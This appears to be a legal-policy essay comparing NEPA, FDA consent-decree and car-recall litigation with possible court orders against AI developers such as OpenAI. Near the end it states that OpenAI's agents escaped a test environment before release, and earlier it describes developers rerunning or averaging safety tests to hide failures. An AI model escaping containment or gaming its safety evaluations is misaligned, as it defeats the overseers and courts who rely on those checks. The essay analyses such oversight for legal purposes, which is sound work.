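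The government did not appeal the finding that it had broken NEPA, so the Supreme Court considered only the remedy, according to Dorsey & Whitney (2010), the law firm that represented Forage Genetics. The Court reversed by seven votes to one in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Justice Stephen Breyer, the trial judge's brother, took no part.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a NEPA violation doesn't automatically justify an injunction and that the plaintiff still has to pass the ordinary four-part test. The growers couldn't pass that test for an injunction blocking every partial release, because the department might allow planting only in a remote area with no conventional alfalfa farms, where the gene would be very unlikely to reach the growers' crops. If the department chose conditions that were too weak, the growers could file a new suit and seek an injunction then.

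The Court overturned the ban on planting for a related reason. The ban would have stopped farmers from planting even where a lawful partial release allowed it. Canceling the department's decision had also returned the crop to federal control, so the growers were protected without an injunction. Alito called an injunction "a drastic and extraordinary remedy," according to JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down injunction against genetically modified seed* (2010), and saw no need for one when a milder remedy was enough.

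The nonprofits that want to cap what five AI companies may build would face this reasoning in federal court. A judge might ask why a company couldn't release a more capable model to a small group of vetted users, or without internet access. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 was roughly this kind of release.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, partly because the trial judge had found that the department had little capacity to monitor the crop. His concern applies equally to AI. Conditions on a partial release do little good unless somebody can check that the company follows them, so Alito's reasoning makes a monitor more important.

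The ruling partly favored the growers. The original decision to deregulate the crop remained canceled, so farmers still could not lawfully plant new fields of it. The Court also agreed that the growers had standing because they would have to pay to test their crops for the gene, a cost that counted as an injury even if the tests found nothing. A business that pays to defend its computers against AI agents might make a similar argument. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that spending money to guard against a speculative threat does not establish standing, so the business would need evidence that the agents were likely to reach its computers.

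In December 2010 the Agriculture Department finished its impact statement, which considered a partial release with isolation distances and regional limits. The following month it lifted all restrictions on the crop, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2013. The lawsuit had kept farmers from planting new fields for nearly four years. It also led to the study the growers had sued for, which the department used to justify the release they had tried to prevent.

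### The collider and the end of the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider smashes particles together in a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border. It belongs to CERN, a European intergovernmental laboratory. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, asked a federal court in Honolulu to stop CERN and several US agencies from operating it until the agencies had complied with NEPA.

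The plaintiffs said the collisions might destroy the planet by creating a small black hole that swallowed the Earth, a "strangelet" that turned all other matter into more of itself, or a particle called a magnetic monopole that set off another runaway reaction. They acknowledged that scientists had competing theories about what would happen. The government submitted a review by CERN's own safety group, which found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter.

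In September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* without deciding who was right. She concluded that she had no jurisdiction because the Large Hadron Collider was not a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the machine's $5.84 billion cost, or about 9 percent, and courts had already held that a 10 percent share was too little. It had agreed to help build 38 of about 1,890 magnets, and it could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote.

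She added that Congress had not passed NEPA so that scientists could hold this debate in federal court. The court had not paused the collider, which had already started up by then. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) mentions that it ran for nine days before breaking down.

Wagner lost his appeal over the Large Hadron Collider in 2010 because he had not shown a "credible threat of harm," according to Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*. The appeals judges also noted that the United States did not control the collider, so an American impact statement would not have prevented any harm. Their first reason was a ruling on standing. They held that a speculative fear did not entitle Wagner to a hearing on the science, and they did not weigh one physicist's calculations against another's.

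NEPA is even less likely to apply to a private AI model than to the collider. Congress amended the act in 2023 to exclude projects with little or no federal funding, and the largest AI developers mostly spend their own money.

### Judging the scientists instead of the science

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, tried to work out what a judge should do if the court did have jurisdiction over a case like Wagner's. He thought the ordinary injunction test would stop working when the alleged harm was the loss of the planet, as Posner's formula does when a plaintiff alleges a big enough disaster.

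Expert testimony would not solve the judge's problem, because, as Johnson observed, "every potential expert witness has a personal stake in the matter." The physicists who understood the collider best wanted careers in physics, and the people who thought it might kill everyone had an even stronger interest in the outcome.

Johnson's solution was for judges to examine the people and institutions behind a safety claim, which they can do without mastering the physics. He proposed looking for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias. He expected other cases to need the same tools, and in 2009 he already listed "artificially intelligent machines" among the possible threats. For an AI developer, his approach might look like this:

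| What might be wrong with the safety claim | Evidence a judge could examine |
|---|---|
| Defective theory | Whether the company's earlier predictions about its models came true |
| Faulty scientific work | Whether outsiders repeated the safety tests and got the same results |
| Credulity and neglect | Whether managers overruled staff who wanted more testing, as Florida alleges about GPT-4o |
| Bias | Who pays the testers, and which witnesses own shares in the company |

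The collider's history gives a judge some reason to look at the theory. Around 1999, physicists were saying that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. Two years later, some theorists calculated that the new collider might make about one black hole every second. CERN's reviewers then relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that small black holes evaporate, though nobody had observed this happening. In 2008 they added evidence from dense old stars called white dwarfs, which have survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. This last argument is by far the strongest, because it rests on things astronomers can see. Still, a judge with no training in physics could notice that the experts had remained confident while their reasons changed.

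Johnson's approach can help a judge decide how far to trust a safety claim, but it has a serious limit in that it can't show how likely the disaster is. People with a stake in a project are often right about it, and CERN's physicists evidently were, since the collider has run for years without causing the feared disaster. Doubts about a company's witnesses are therefore a good reason to order an independent test, but a weaker reason to order a pause. Similar doubts apply to the plaintiffs' witnesses. A researcher who has built a career on warning about AI has a stake in the outcome, as does a former employee who still owns the company's stock.

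### What could a judge order an AI developer to finish?

Because an agency had skipped a step that a statute required, Sirica and Breyer could act without deciding how dangerous the bacteria or the alfalfa were. They didn't need to invent a test or a pass mark. They could order the agency to finish the step, which gave the order a clear end point. The plaintiffs could also affect private companies this way. Monsanto's alfalfa could not be planted without the department's permission, so canceling that permission was enough to stop new planting.

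An AI model needs no federal approval, so a judge has no approval to cancel. The voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 resembles NIH's review of private firms, which the agency was free to skip. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act or a similar law, plaintiffs could challenge an approval the new regulator granted without the required checks.

Some plaintiffs may try to use NEPA by suing over a federal permit for a data center or its power supply. The Supreme Court made such a suit much harder in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and then approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court threw out the approval, ruling that the board had not adequately studied the extra drilling at one end and the extra refining at the other.

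The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges must give agencies substantial deference about what to study and in how much detail, and that an agency need not examine the effects of separate projects. An agency that approves a power line for a data center would therefore have a strong argument that any model a company later trains there is a separate project. The agency might have to study the line's effect on wetlands, but it would not have to study the chance that the model escapes.

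Kavanaugh also wrote that a flaw in an impact statement does not necessarily require a court to cancel the approval. That weakens the remedy that kept the alfalfa restricted even after the growers lost in the Supreme Court. NIH might still lose the *Heckler* case today because it had written no assessment, but a short, reasonable one would probably have been enough to let Lindow plant his potatoes.

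State law offers AI plaintiffs more. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. If a company released a model without the report, a judge could see the omission as easily as Sirica saw NIH's. But the act provides for penalties and doesn't say that a court may block a model's release. The nonprofits could try to use the violation as the basis for a suit under the Unfair Competition Law, but the company would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general.

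A company's public safety claims can also define a step if it has promised to run a particular test before every release. But the company wrote the promise and can change it before the next model.

Of these steps, only Illinois's yearly audits will have to involve an outsider. NIH and the Agriculture Department judged their own decisions, and a California developer can satisfy SB 53 by truthfully reporting that no outside evaluator took part. If an Illinois developer missed an audit, a judge willing to order one could use the statute's requirements for the auditor's independence, access and task.

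## What courts have ordered for drugs and medical devices

For decades, American judges have ordered drug and device makers to stop production, hire outside experts and wait for permission to restart. Florida wants something similar from OpenAI. But in nearly all of the drug and device cases, the judge acted at the request of the FDA, which already had manufacturing rules, had inspected the factory, and had staff who could check whether the company had fixed the problem.

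### How the FDA gets a factory stopped

Federal law bans the sale of "adulterated" drugs and devices. A drug counts as adulterated if its maker does not follow current good manufacturing practice, the FDA's minimum rules for making drugs, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. Device makers must follow similar rules. The government can therefore win a case without proving that a product hurt anyone.

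Section 332 of title 21 of the US Code, *Injunction proceedings*, lets federal district courts restrain most violations of the food and drug law "for cause shown." The FDA has to refer these cases to the Justice Department for filing. Private parties can't file them, because section 337 reserves enforcement for the federal government, apart from some food cases that states may bring. A patient who learns that a factory is breaking the rules can report it, or sue for an injury under state law, but can't use the federal statute to close the factory.

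The FDA usually tries warning letters and recalls before seeking an injunction. *Deconstructing the Consent Decree* (2020), published by the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI), explains that injunction cases take a lot of time to prepare and then tie up agency staff in monitoring. The government often reserves injunctions for companies that have a long history of violations and have broken promises to improve.

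Once the FDA decides to act, it is supposed to move fast. Its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) tells staff that a request for a preliminary injunction is generally too late if the evidence is more than 60 days old. Florida's motion against OpenAI, filed on September 28, might well have been too late under that rule because it relied partly on a break-in from July.

### What a typical decree requires

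Most of these cases end in a consent decree. The terms vary, but the usual sequence is:

1. The company stops making or shipping the affected products, sometimes with exceptions for patients who have no good alternative.
2. It hires an outside expert to inspect its operations.
3. The expert certifies in writing that the company has met the terms, and the company sends the FDA a list of its corrections.
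4. The FDA makes its own inspection and, if satisfied, notifies the company in writing that it may resume.
5. The FDA inspects again after three or four months, then every quarter until the company has complied for a full year, and at least once a year after that.

The company pays for the expert and for the FDA's inspections. Many decrees also require the expert to return for regular audits, and set in advance a penalty for each day the company is out of compliance, which avoids a dispute over the amount. If the company violates the decree, the government can ask the court to shut it down again or hold it in contempt. After about five years of unbroken compliance, the FDA usually does not oppose a request to end the decree.

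The company chooses and pays the expert, who is therefore less independent than one appointed by a judge. The FDA doesn't approve the choice, but it can reject the expert's report if the work is incomplete or there is an obvious conflict of interest. The factory stays closed until the FDA is satisfied, so an expert who is lenient with the company may only delay the reopening.

The government also tends to name executives as defendants. According to the FDA manual, this gives them a personal reason to fix the problem and makes it harder to escape an injunction by renaming the company. Florida similarly sued Altman along with OpenAI.

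### Barr Laboratories and the failed batches

The two sides write a consent decree together, so it is weak evidence of what a judge can work out alone. Barr Laboratories, a drug maker, fought the FDA in court instead, and the judge had to decide when a company may disregard a failed test.

FDA inspectors criticized Barr Laboratories' testing in 1989 and 1991, and in February 1992 they listed 122 problems at its two plants. Barr sued in April, complaining that the agency was making up its rules as it went along, and the government sued in June. Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey heard the government's request for a preliminary injunction that summer and fall, and decided it on February 4, 1993, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*.

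The regulations required companies to investigate unexplained test results and reject any batch that failed its specifications, but they didn't define failure. For example, if the tablets in a batch had to contain between 90 and 110 percent of the dose on the label and the first test gave 89 percent, the FDA would consider the batch a failure unless Barr could show that the test was invalid. The FDA's expert would have applied this rule even to one bad tablet in a million. Barr thought a bad result was only a reason to test again.

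Wolin called the FDA's approach "extreme," but he could also see that Barr's would let a company keep testing until it got the answer it wanted. He set out rules of his own:

- The company has to start investigating before it retests. For a single bad result, the analyst and a supervisor review the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and record what they find.
- If the laboratory made a mistake, a small retest can replace the bad result. If something went wrong in manufacturing, retesting can't rescue the batch.
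- If nobody can find the cause, the company needs enough further tests to tell a fluke from a bad batch, and its written procedure must say in advance when testing stops.
- The company can't take a fresh sample from the batch unless it has evidence that the first one was unrepresentative, or the official test method allows it.
- A good average doesn't excuse a bad result. Scores of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, which passes, although two of the three tests failed.

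He did not set a number of retests, which he considered a matter of scientific judgment. But he cited an FDA inspector's testimony that seven passes out of eight might be enough to overcome a bad result, while five out of six would not.

Wolin could do this without being a chemist because the duty to investigate came from the regulations and the numerical limits came from the United States Pharmacopeia, a private body that sets drug standards. For the rest, he took what made the most sense from each side's witnesses, including the example of 89, 89 and 92 from Barr's own statistician.

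The government also faced an easier test than the one in *Winter*. It had to show that Barr had broken the law and was likely to do so again. Wolin then presumed irreparable harm because Congress had already decided that adulterated drugs endanger the public. That presumption is less secure since *Starbucks*, because the words "for cause shown" may not be clear enough to exempt the FDA from the full *Winter* test.

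Barr had made many improvements by the time of the hearing. Wolin gave it only partial credit, since the threat of the lawsuit had prompted them and he couldn't be confident that they would last. A judge might treat OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on the day of Florida's motion, with the same caution. The improvements did persuade Wolin not to shut Barr down, and he went through its products individually instead:

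| What Wolin ordered | How many |
|---|---|
| Stop distribution until Barr validates the product | 24 products |
| Validate the product, but keep selling batches tested under the new rules | 15 products |
| Recall a batch already sold | 12 of the 15 batches at issue |

To validate a product, a company must show that its manufacturing process reliably produces the intended result. The order therefore paused the 24 products and set a definite condition for ending the pause. Under a later consent order, Barr also had to report every out-of-range test on any suspended product it brought back for two years after the FDA approved the product's return, according to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*.

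Wolin's rules bound only Barr, but the FDA used them more widely. It sent its district offices a summary of the ruling that spring and added parts of it to a revised guide for inspecting drug laboratories that August, as Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* reported. In 2006 the agency issued separate guidance on investigating out-of-range results. Fuller worried that a judge who decides one dispute can't see how the decision will affect everyone else. Here an agency could consider whether the judge's answer would work elsewhere before applying it to the industry.

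The same problem arises when an AI model fails a safety test. A chatbot's answers vary between runs, so a single harmful reply may or may not indicate a real problem. A developer could rerun the test until the model passed, or hide a bad score on self-harm by averaging it with good scores on other subjects. A judge could forbid both practices without understanding how the model works.

### Paying to keep the medicine flowing

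Schering-Plough was much bigger than Barr, and a total shutdown would have hurt many more patients. In 1999 and 2000, the company recalled 59 million asthma inhalers because some might have contained no medicine. The FDA inspected the company's plants in New Jersey and Puerto Rico 13 times from 1998 on and found violations affecting about 125 drugs.

In a May 2002 consent decree, Schering-Plough agreed to pay $500 million, then the largest such payment in the FDA's history, and to stop making 73 products. It could keep selling its more important drugs while it validated them one by one and outside experts checked its work.

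The decree set deadlines rather than ordering a full stop. The company could owe $15,000 per business day for each missed step in the plan to repair its plants. If it failed to validate a drug on time, it could keep selling the drug but had to pay 24.6 percent of the drug's US sales. The decree capped these further payments at $175 million. On a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, 24.6 percent comes to about $670,000 a day, so the percentage put far more pressure on the company than the daily fine. A court dissolved the decree in 2007, after about five years.

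A judge reluctant to take a chatbot away from its users could likewise approve a settlement under which the company gives up a share of its revenue until it passes an outside test. Users would still bear the risk in the meantime, which is harder to defend when the fault can kill them.

The decree against Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, turned out worse. The FDA had blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs in 2008, and had found that it submitted false data in applications for approval. In January 2012 a federal court in Maryland entered a decree that barred several Ranbaxy factories from making drugs for the US market until they complied. The decree also required Ranbaxy to hire outside experts to audit its data, and to withdraw any application that contained false statements. In 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company paid $500 million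 in criminal and civil penalties.

The decree let the FDA extend the restrictions to other Ranbaxy factories if it found violations there. The FDA extended them to a plant in Mohali in September 2013 and to one in Toansa four months later. Inspectors at Toansa found that staff were retesting failed materials until they got acceptable results, and not reporting the failures. Wolin had forbidden Barr to do the same thing, in a ruling that followed inspections 21 years before those at Toansa.

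Sun Pharmaceutical later bought Ranbaxy. In April 2023 the FDA found new problems at Mohali and told Sun to take corrective steps before releasing more batches to the United States. Eleven years of court supervision hadn't reliably fixed the factories. It's hard to say whether decrees generally work badly, because the government seeks them against the companies with the worst records, some of which would probably keep breaking the rules whatever a court did. But the decree let the FDA restrict a newly inspected factory without starting another lawsuit.

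An AI decree would need a similar clause. If the decree covered only the model that led to the lawsuit, the company could move on to its next model before the monitor had finished. Someone would also have to decide when to use the clause, as the FDA did at Mohali and Toansa.

### Pumps, breathing machines and shortages

Medtronic's SynchroMed II is a pump that surgeons implant in patients with severe pain or muscle spasms. It delivers a drug into the fluid around the spine, so a fault can cause a dangerous overdose or leave the patient without treatment. Between 2006 and 2013 the FDA inspected the company's facilities five times and sent it three warning letters.

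In April 2015 Medtronic agreed to a consent decree covering the design, manufacture and distribution of the pump. It had to stop supplying new pumps, except in limited cases such as when a doctor determined that a patient needed one. An outside expert would help it correct the design and manufacturing problems. The FDA lifted the limits on distribution in October 2017, and periodic audits continued.

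The restriction lasted two and a half years, on top of nine years of inspections and warnings. Most AI models would be obsolete by then. The exception for patients in need is a more useful precedent. A court that paused sales of a chatbot could let a hospital keep using it under a doctor's supervision, although the company would have to prevent everyone else from using the exception.

A more recent decree still affects Philips, which makes machines that blow air into the lungs of people whose breathing stops during sleep. In June 2021 it recalled millions of them because the foam that muffled their noise could break down into particles that patients might breathe in. According to *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m* (Darroch, 2026), US regulators acted after learning that Philips had received complaints and warnings about the foam for years.

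The company stopped selling new machines in the United States in 2021 because it needed them to replace the recalled ones, according to its announcement of the decree. Talks about a decree began in July 2022, and a federal court in Pennsylvania entered it in April 2024, nearly three years after the recall. The order therefore mainly took away the company's choice about when to start selling again.

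The FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics* describes a decree that requires Philips to repair, replace or in some cases refund the recalled machines. Philips can't do most manufacturing at the named facilities until the FDA gives written notice of compliance. It also generally can't sell a replacement model abroad until it has served the eligible American patients waiting for that model and has enough in stock for another 12 months of US demand.

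The decree also gave Philips ten days to hire an independent expert on testing. The expert had to review the company's tests of its new silicone foam, including those it hadn't yet run, and judge whether they could show that the foam was safe for the life of the machine. If the expert found gaps, Philips had to send the FDA a plan for filling them. This kind of audit costs less than repeating every test, and a court could order an AI developer to undergo one before a release. It would help most where the company has tested extensively but for the wrong danger.

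Philips (2026) said in February that it would resume US sales of new machines only after meeting the decree's requirements. An outside expert has to inspect its facilities and certify that they comply, and the company has to finish the recall work. Philips can still sell masks and spare parts. It can also sell certain devices that the FDA considers medically necessary, but it has to give up the profits from those sales.

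In November, Philips announced an agreement in principle to pay the US government €288 million over the machines. Its chief executive, Roy Jakobs, a defendant in the government's 2024 case, said the settlement would let the company focus on innovation again. A payment alone does not meet the decree's conditions for resuming sales.

The evidence that the foam seriously harmed people has weakened. Philips says its testing found that the sleep machines were not expected to cause appreciable harm, and it cites 13 studies that found no link between such machines and cancer in patients with sleep apnea. The company has an interest in this conclusion, though it used independent laboratories. Testing of its ventilators continues. Philips also paid €1.1 billion to settle users' claims, without admitting liability. The sales restriction depends on whether the factories and the complaint system meet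 the rules, and never required proof of cancer, so Philips can't end it by showing that the foam did no serious harm.

A plaintiff in an AI case would want the same advantage. Experts might well agree on whether a developer followed up on reports of dangerous behavior, even if they disagree about the chance of catastrophe.

How much a pause harms patients depends largely on whether they can get the product elsewhere. The FDA believed that other manufacturers could meet the demand for breathing machines. Genzyme's patients had fewer options. In 2009 a virus contaminated the company's Boston plant, which made drugs for rare inherited diseases, and the resulting shortage left people with Fabry disease on reduced doses. The shortage began before the May 2010 consent decree, under which Genzyme paid $175 million. The court still had to avoid making it worse, and the decree let Genzyme keep making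 essential drugs at the plant under an outside expert's supervision.

Most people who lost access to ChatGPT could switch to another chatbot the same day, so the public could bear a pause on that one product fairly easily.

### Utah Medical and the limits of deference

Companies gave the FDA most of what it wanted in the decrees, but the case of Utah Medical Products shows that judges don't have to follow the agency. Utah Medical is a $26-million company that makes devices for childbirth and newborn care. The FDA had criticized its factory in several inspections starting in 2001. In August 2004, the government asked a court to stop the company's sales until it complied with the device rules to the FDA's satisfaction.

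The case went to trial in the fall of 2005 before Judge Bruce Jenkins of the US District Court for the District of Utah. In *United States of America v. Utah Medical Products, Inc* (2005), he noted that the safety of the company's products had never been at issue. During the case, the government dropped its demand for a halt to sales and asked only for an order requiring the company to follow the regulations. The parties still disputed whether Utah Medical had properly validated its plastic-molding machines and software, and whether it handled complaints uniformly.

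The FDA's experts said that validation required separate checks of a machine's installation, operation and performance. They took this from industry publications, which Judge Jenkins said were not part of the regulations. Utah Medical lacked some records of its machines' original installation, so its engineers had tested the installation again in 2004 and documented the results. Jenkins accepted this, writing that "many roads lead to Rome." He found that the company now complied with the regulations, saw no sense in ordering it to do what it was already doing, and dismissed the case.

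The government did not appeal, as Dickinson (2006) reported in *FDA's Case against Utah Medical Is Over*. Lawyers still discuss the ruling, according to Alston & Bird's *20 Years On, Outcome of FDA v. Utah Medical Still Reverberates* (2025). Since February 2026, the FDA's device regulation has expressly incorporated an international quality standard. The agency can now cite that standard as law, which would have helped it at the trial.

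Jenkins and Wolin both found the regulations vague but reached opposite results, in large part because the facts differed. Barr had released batches after failed tests, while Utah Medical had documented its procedures and nobody called its products unsafe. A state that sues an AI company will do better with records of failed safety tests than with proof that the company skipped a step the state's experts recommend.

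The FDA had wanted "edge of failure" testing, which finds the settings at which a process stops working. Jenkins thought this pointless when engineers had specified what did work and had years of experience to support it. That conclusion would be risky to carry over to AI. A molding machine's operators can stay within a known range of temperatures and pressures, but a chatbot's users can type anything, so its developer can't keep it within the tested range. Looking for the point of failure is a large part of an AI safety test's purpose.

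### Lawsuits without the agency

The FDA has sometimes opposed plaintiffs seeking court orders. In August 2002 Mariana Pfaelzer, a federal judge in Los Angeles, ordered GlaxoSmithKline to stop running television commercials that described its antidepressant Paxil as not habit-forming. Patients had sued over severe symptoms they suffered when they stopped taking the drug.

The government objected that the FDA had reviewed the commercials and accepted the claim. The agency argued that withdrawal symptoms didn't make a drug habit-forming and that a court should leave that judgment to the experts. In October Pfaelzer reversed herself and refused the injunction, but she did not accept that federal law prevented the patients from suing over the advertising.

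The patients had identified a real problem, whatever its proper name. In 2003 the estimated rate of withdrawal reactions in the drug's British leaflet rose from 0.2 percent to 25 percent. The episode supports Florida's argument that a court can be useful before experts fully understand a risk, but it also shows how hard it is to keep an injunction when the responsible agency tells the judge that the product is fine. No federal agency has formally approved ChatGPT's safety claims, so OpenAI can't use this defense against Florida.

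In November 2022, medical groups opposed to abortion sued the FDA in Amarillo, Texas, to remove its approval of the abortion pill mifepristone altogether. The FDA had approved the drug in 2000 and loosened the conditions for its use in 2016 and 2021. On April 7, 2023, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk suspended the original approval but gave the government a week to appeal.

An appeals court kept the approval in place but would have brought back older restrictions, including a ban on sending the pills by mail. On April 21 the Supreme Court put the whole order on hold. The suspension never took effect, and in June 2024 the Court ruled that the groups lacked standing. Missouri, Kansas and Idaho had already joined the challenge and continued it, and in September 2025 Kacsmaryk transferred their case to a federal court in Missouri. Louisiana filed a separate suit against the FDA the next month.

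Kacsmaryk had relied partly on two studies that suggested the pill was more dangerous than the FDA believed. Their publisher, Sage, retracted both in February 2024, citing problems with their methods and undisclosed conflicts of interest. A judge can rely on flawed studies in any case with scientific evidence, but the risk is greater when the judge overrules an agency that has studied the product for two decades. In an AI case, there may be no such agency to catch the mistake.

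Nonprofits have done better when they asked a court to make the FDA enforce the law. E-cigarettes legally needed the FDA's authorization, but in 2017 the agency gave companies until 2022 to apply for products already on sale. Public-health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the FDA had no power to waive the requirement for so long. He ordered the agency to require applications within ten months, a deadline that was later extended because of the pandemic. Companies applied for more than 6 million products, and the FDA rejected the great majority.

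The e-cigarette case is probably the clearest example of a private lawsuit producing safety reviews across a whole industry. Congress had already required the reviews and the FDA had staff to carry them out, so the judge only had to set a deadline. The MONITOR Act would let nonprofits bring the same kind of lawsuit over AI.

### Running an AI pause without an FDA

Until Congress passes something like that, a judge who wanted to pause an AI product would have to find substitutes for most of what the FDA does:

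| What a drug or device decree relies on | What a judge could use for AI |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing rules written in advance | The company's own safety promises, a state statute, or a pass mark in the order |
| FDA inspectors who can enter the factory | Discovery before trial, and access terms in the order afterward |
| An outside expert who certifies the repairs | A testing firm, though few have experience with the most powerful models |
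| The FDA's written permission to resume | A ruling by the judge, based on a monitor's report |
| Regular inspections for years | The same monitor, at the company's expense |

The written permission may be the hardest to replace. Philips and the FDA can settle most questions about Philips's factories without going to the judge. If an AI company and its monitor disagreed about whether a model was ready, the judge would have to hear both sides, perhaps with new experts. A company that released a model every two months could have 30 such disputes over a five-year decree. The parties could avoid most of them by agreeing that the monitor's decision stands unless it is clearly unreasonable, but a company has little reason to accept that term unless it fears a worse outcome at trial.

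Drug companies have more to fear, because the FDA can delay their next drug. A company in trouble with the FDA will need the agency's approval for that drug and its cooperation on many others, and the FDA can hold up an application because the factory that would make the drug breaks the rules. It did this to Schering-Plough in 2001 with Clarinex, the intended successor to the company's best-selling allergy drug, the year before the company signed its decree. A state attorney general has no such power over OpenAI. The state can threaten penalties, embarrassing evidence and a jury trial. Those threats may be enough to get an audit of one product, but they are less likely to make the company accept years of control over its releases.

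Setting a safety standard is easier if the order is narrow. Wolin built a workable set of rules from a vague duty to investigate and a range of acceptable test results. An order about Wren, the imaginary companion chatbot, could similarly require the company to investigate every report that Wren encouraged self-harm, and set a maximum rate of harmful replies. Nobody has a comparable range of acceptable test results for "aligned with human values," the condition in the eight states' suits.

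The decrees also mostly did not restrict research. Medtronic's covered the design of one pump, but Schering-Plough could keep looking for new drugs while it repaired its plants, and Philips can develop new breathing machines that it isn't yet allowed to sell in the United States. The decrees are good precedents for taking a faulty chatbot off the market until an outsider has checked the repair. A plaintiff who wants to stop a company from training its next model would have to explain why AI development needs a restriction that courts have not usually imposed even on companies that sold adulterated drugs. The best answer is that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment before their release, whereas an unfinished drug stays in the laboratory.

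## What courts have ordered for cars and automated driving

Car regulation is a closer comparison for AI than drug regulation, because carmakers certify their own vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually steps in only if something goes wrong. NHTSA can then demand documents, order a recall and have the Justice Department take the company to court. A state that sues OpenAI has to investigate the product and make its case without NHTSA's engineers or test tracks.

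Even with those advantages, the government lost its best-known attempt to prove in court that a car was unsafe.

### Four thousand complaints and no defect

A 1975 case about pickup trucks whose wheels broke set the legal test for a defect. The government must show a significant number of failures in normal use, but it doesn't have to explain their cause. This test seems easy to meet when thousands of drivers are complaining.

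General Motors (GM) sold about 1.1 million of its 1980 X-cars, which included the Chevrolet Citation. Drivers reported that the back of the car swung around when they braked, even at modest speeds. NHTSA suspected that the rear wheels were locking before the front ones, which can make a car spin. Under pressure from the agency, GM recalled 47,371 of the cars in 1981 and about 240,000 in 1983, without admitting a defect. The government sued in August 1983 to make GM recall the rest and properly fix those it had already recalled.

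Even an expedited trial can take years when the dispute is technical. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the government asked for a preliminary injunction but withdrew the request when the judge offered an early trial. The judge set aside six weeks for the trial, which opened in March 1984, but it took 113 court days over 14 months, with 33 witnesses, 20 of them experts. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 1987, eight years after the first X-cars went on sale.

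The government relied mainly on drivers' accounts. Twelve drivers testified, and NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints that it was prepared to classify as probable rear-wheel lockups. The government also had documents showing that GM's own test drivers had reported lockups before production began, and that a senior vice president had written in 1979, "Don't you know that you never lock the rear wheel brakes first?!!"

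Jackson found for GM because of the test results. The two sides had tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. One measure was brake efficiency, the share of the road's grip that a car can use before any wheel locks. Some competitors' cars that tended to lock their rear wheels first had an efficiency of only 60 percent, while the worst X-cars had at least 70 percent. X-cars also had no more skidding accidents than other cars.

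Complaints about the X-car surged after January 1983, when NHTSA gave television networks film of one spinning out of control. An estimated 53 million people saw it, and GM and the agency received more complaints in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Jackson believed that the drivers had skidded but did not believe they could tell why. Worn tires, a sloping road or a sudden turn of the wheel can all make a car without defects spin.

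The judge also gave the internal documents little weight. Without proof of a defect, he wrote, they showed only that brake engineers hadn't yet invented a perfect brake and were still arguing about it. This matters for Florida, whose complaint relies on warnings from OpenAI's scientists. Such warnings can show that a company knew about a fault, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the fault exists.

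NHTSA's proposed repair was also a problem because it would make the X-cars lock their front wheels first, which keeps a car straighter but lengthens its stopping distance. On a slippery road at 30 miles an hour, an X-car needed 84 feet to stop with its front wheels locked and 67 feet with its rear wheels locked. So the recall might have prevented some spins but caused some collisions, a tradeoff much like the one in Fuller's example of railway crossings.

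The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the result in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), but kept its ruling narrow. It said that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case, and that the government still did not have to provide an engineering explanation for a defect. The difficulty in this case was that skids, unlike broken wheels, also happen in cars without defects.

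A chatbot reply that encourages a teenager's suicide is much more like the broken wheel than the skid. It is recognizable as a failure without testing other chatbots, and the saved conversation is far better evidence than a driver's memory of a skid. A developer can still blame the user, as OpenAI has done in the Raines' case by alleging misuse. Carmakers have a similar defense, but the abuse has to be gross and unforeseeable, and a teenager confiding in a chatbot is neither. A claim that a model is "misaligned" is more like the skid. The plaintiff would probably need systematic tests, and a comparison with rival models could easily help the defendant.

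GM's two recalls before the trial covered nearly 290,000 cars, and the government's lawsuit added no more. GM said it made the 1981 recall to avoid costly litigation and the 1983 recall to calm customers after the bad publicity. Government auditors found long periods with no activity in NHTSA's investigation, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *General Motors X-Car Brake Lock-up*.

### The California judge who ordered a recall

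Private plaintiffs have once persuaded a judge to order a car recall, in October 2000, when Judge Michael Ballachey of the Alameda County Superior Court told Ford to recall up to 1.7 million cars and trucks sold in California. He was the first American judge to do so, Kravets reported in *Judge orders recall of up to 1.7 million Ford cars and trucks*.

*Howard v. Ford* concerned the ignition module, a part that regulates the current to the spark plugs. In 300 models sold between 1983 and 1995, Ford mounted the module near the engine block, where heat could make it fail and stall the engine. CBS News reported that Ballachey found that an engineer had warned Ford about this.

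The owners had sued as a class under California's consumer-protection laws, and the judge's main finding was that Ford had concealed a dangerous condition. He didn't explain in detail why concealment entitled the owners to a recall rather than to money, a weakness that a federal judge pointed out the following year.

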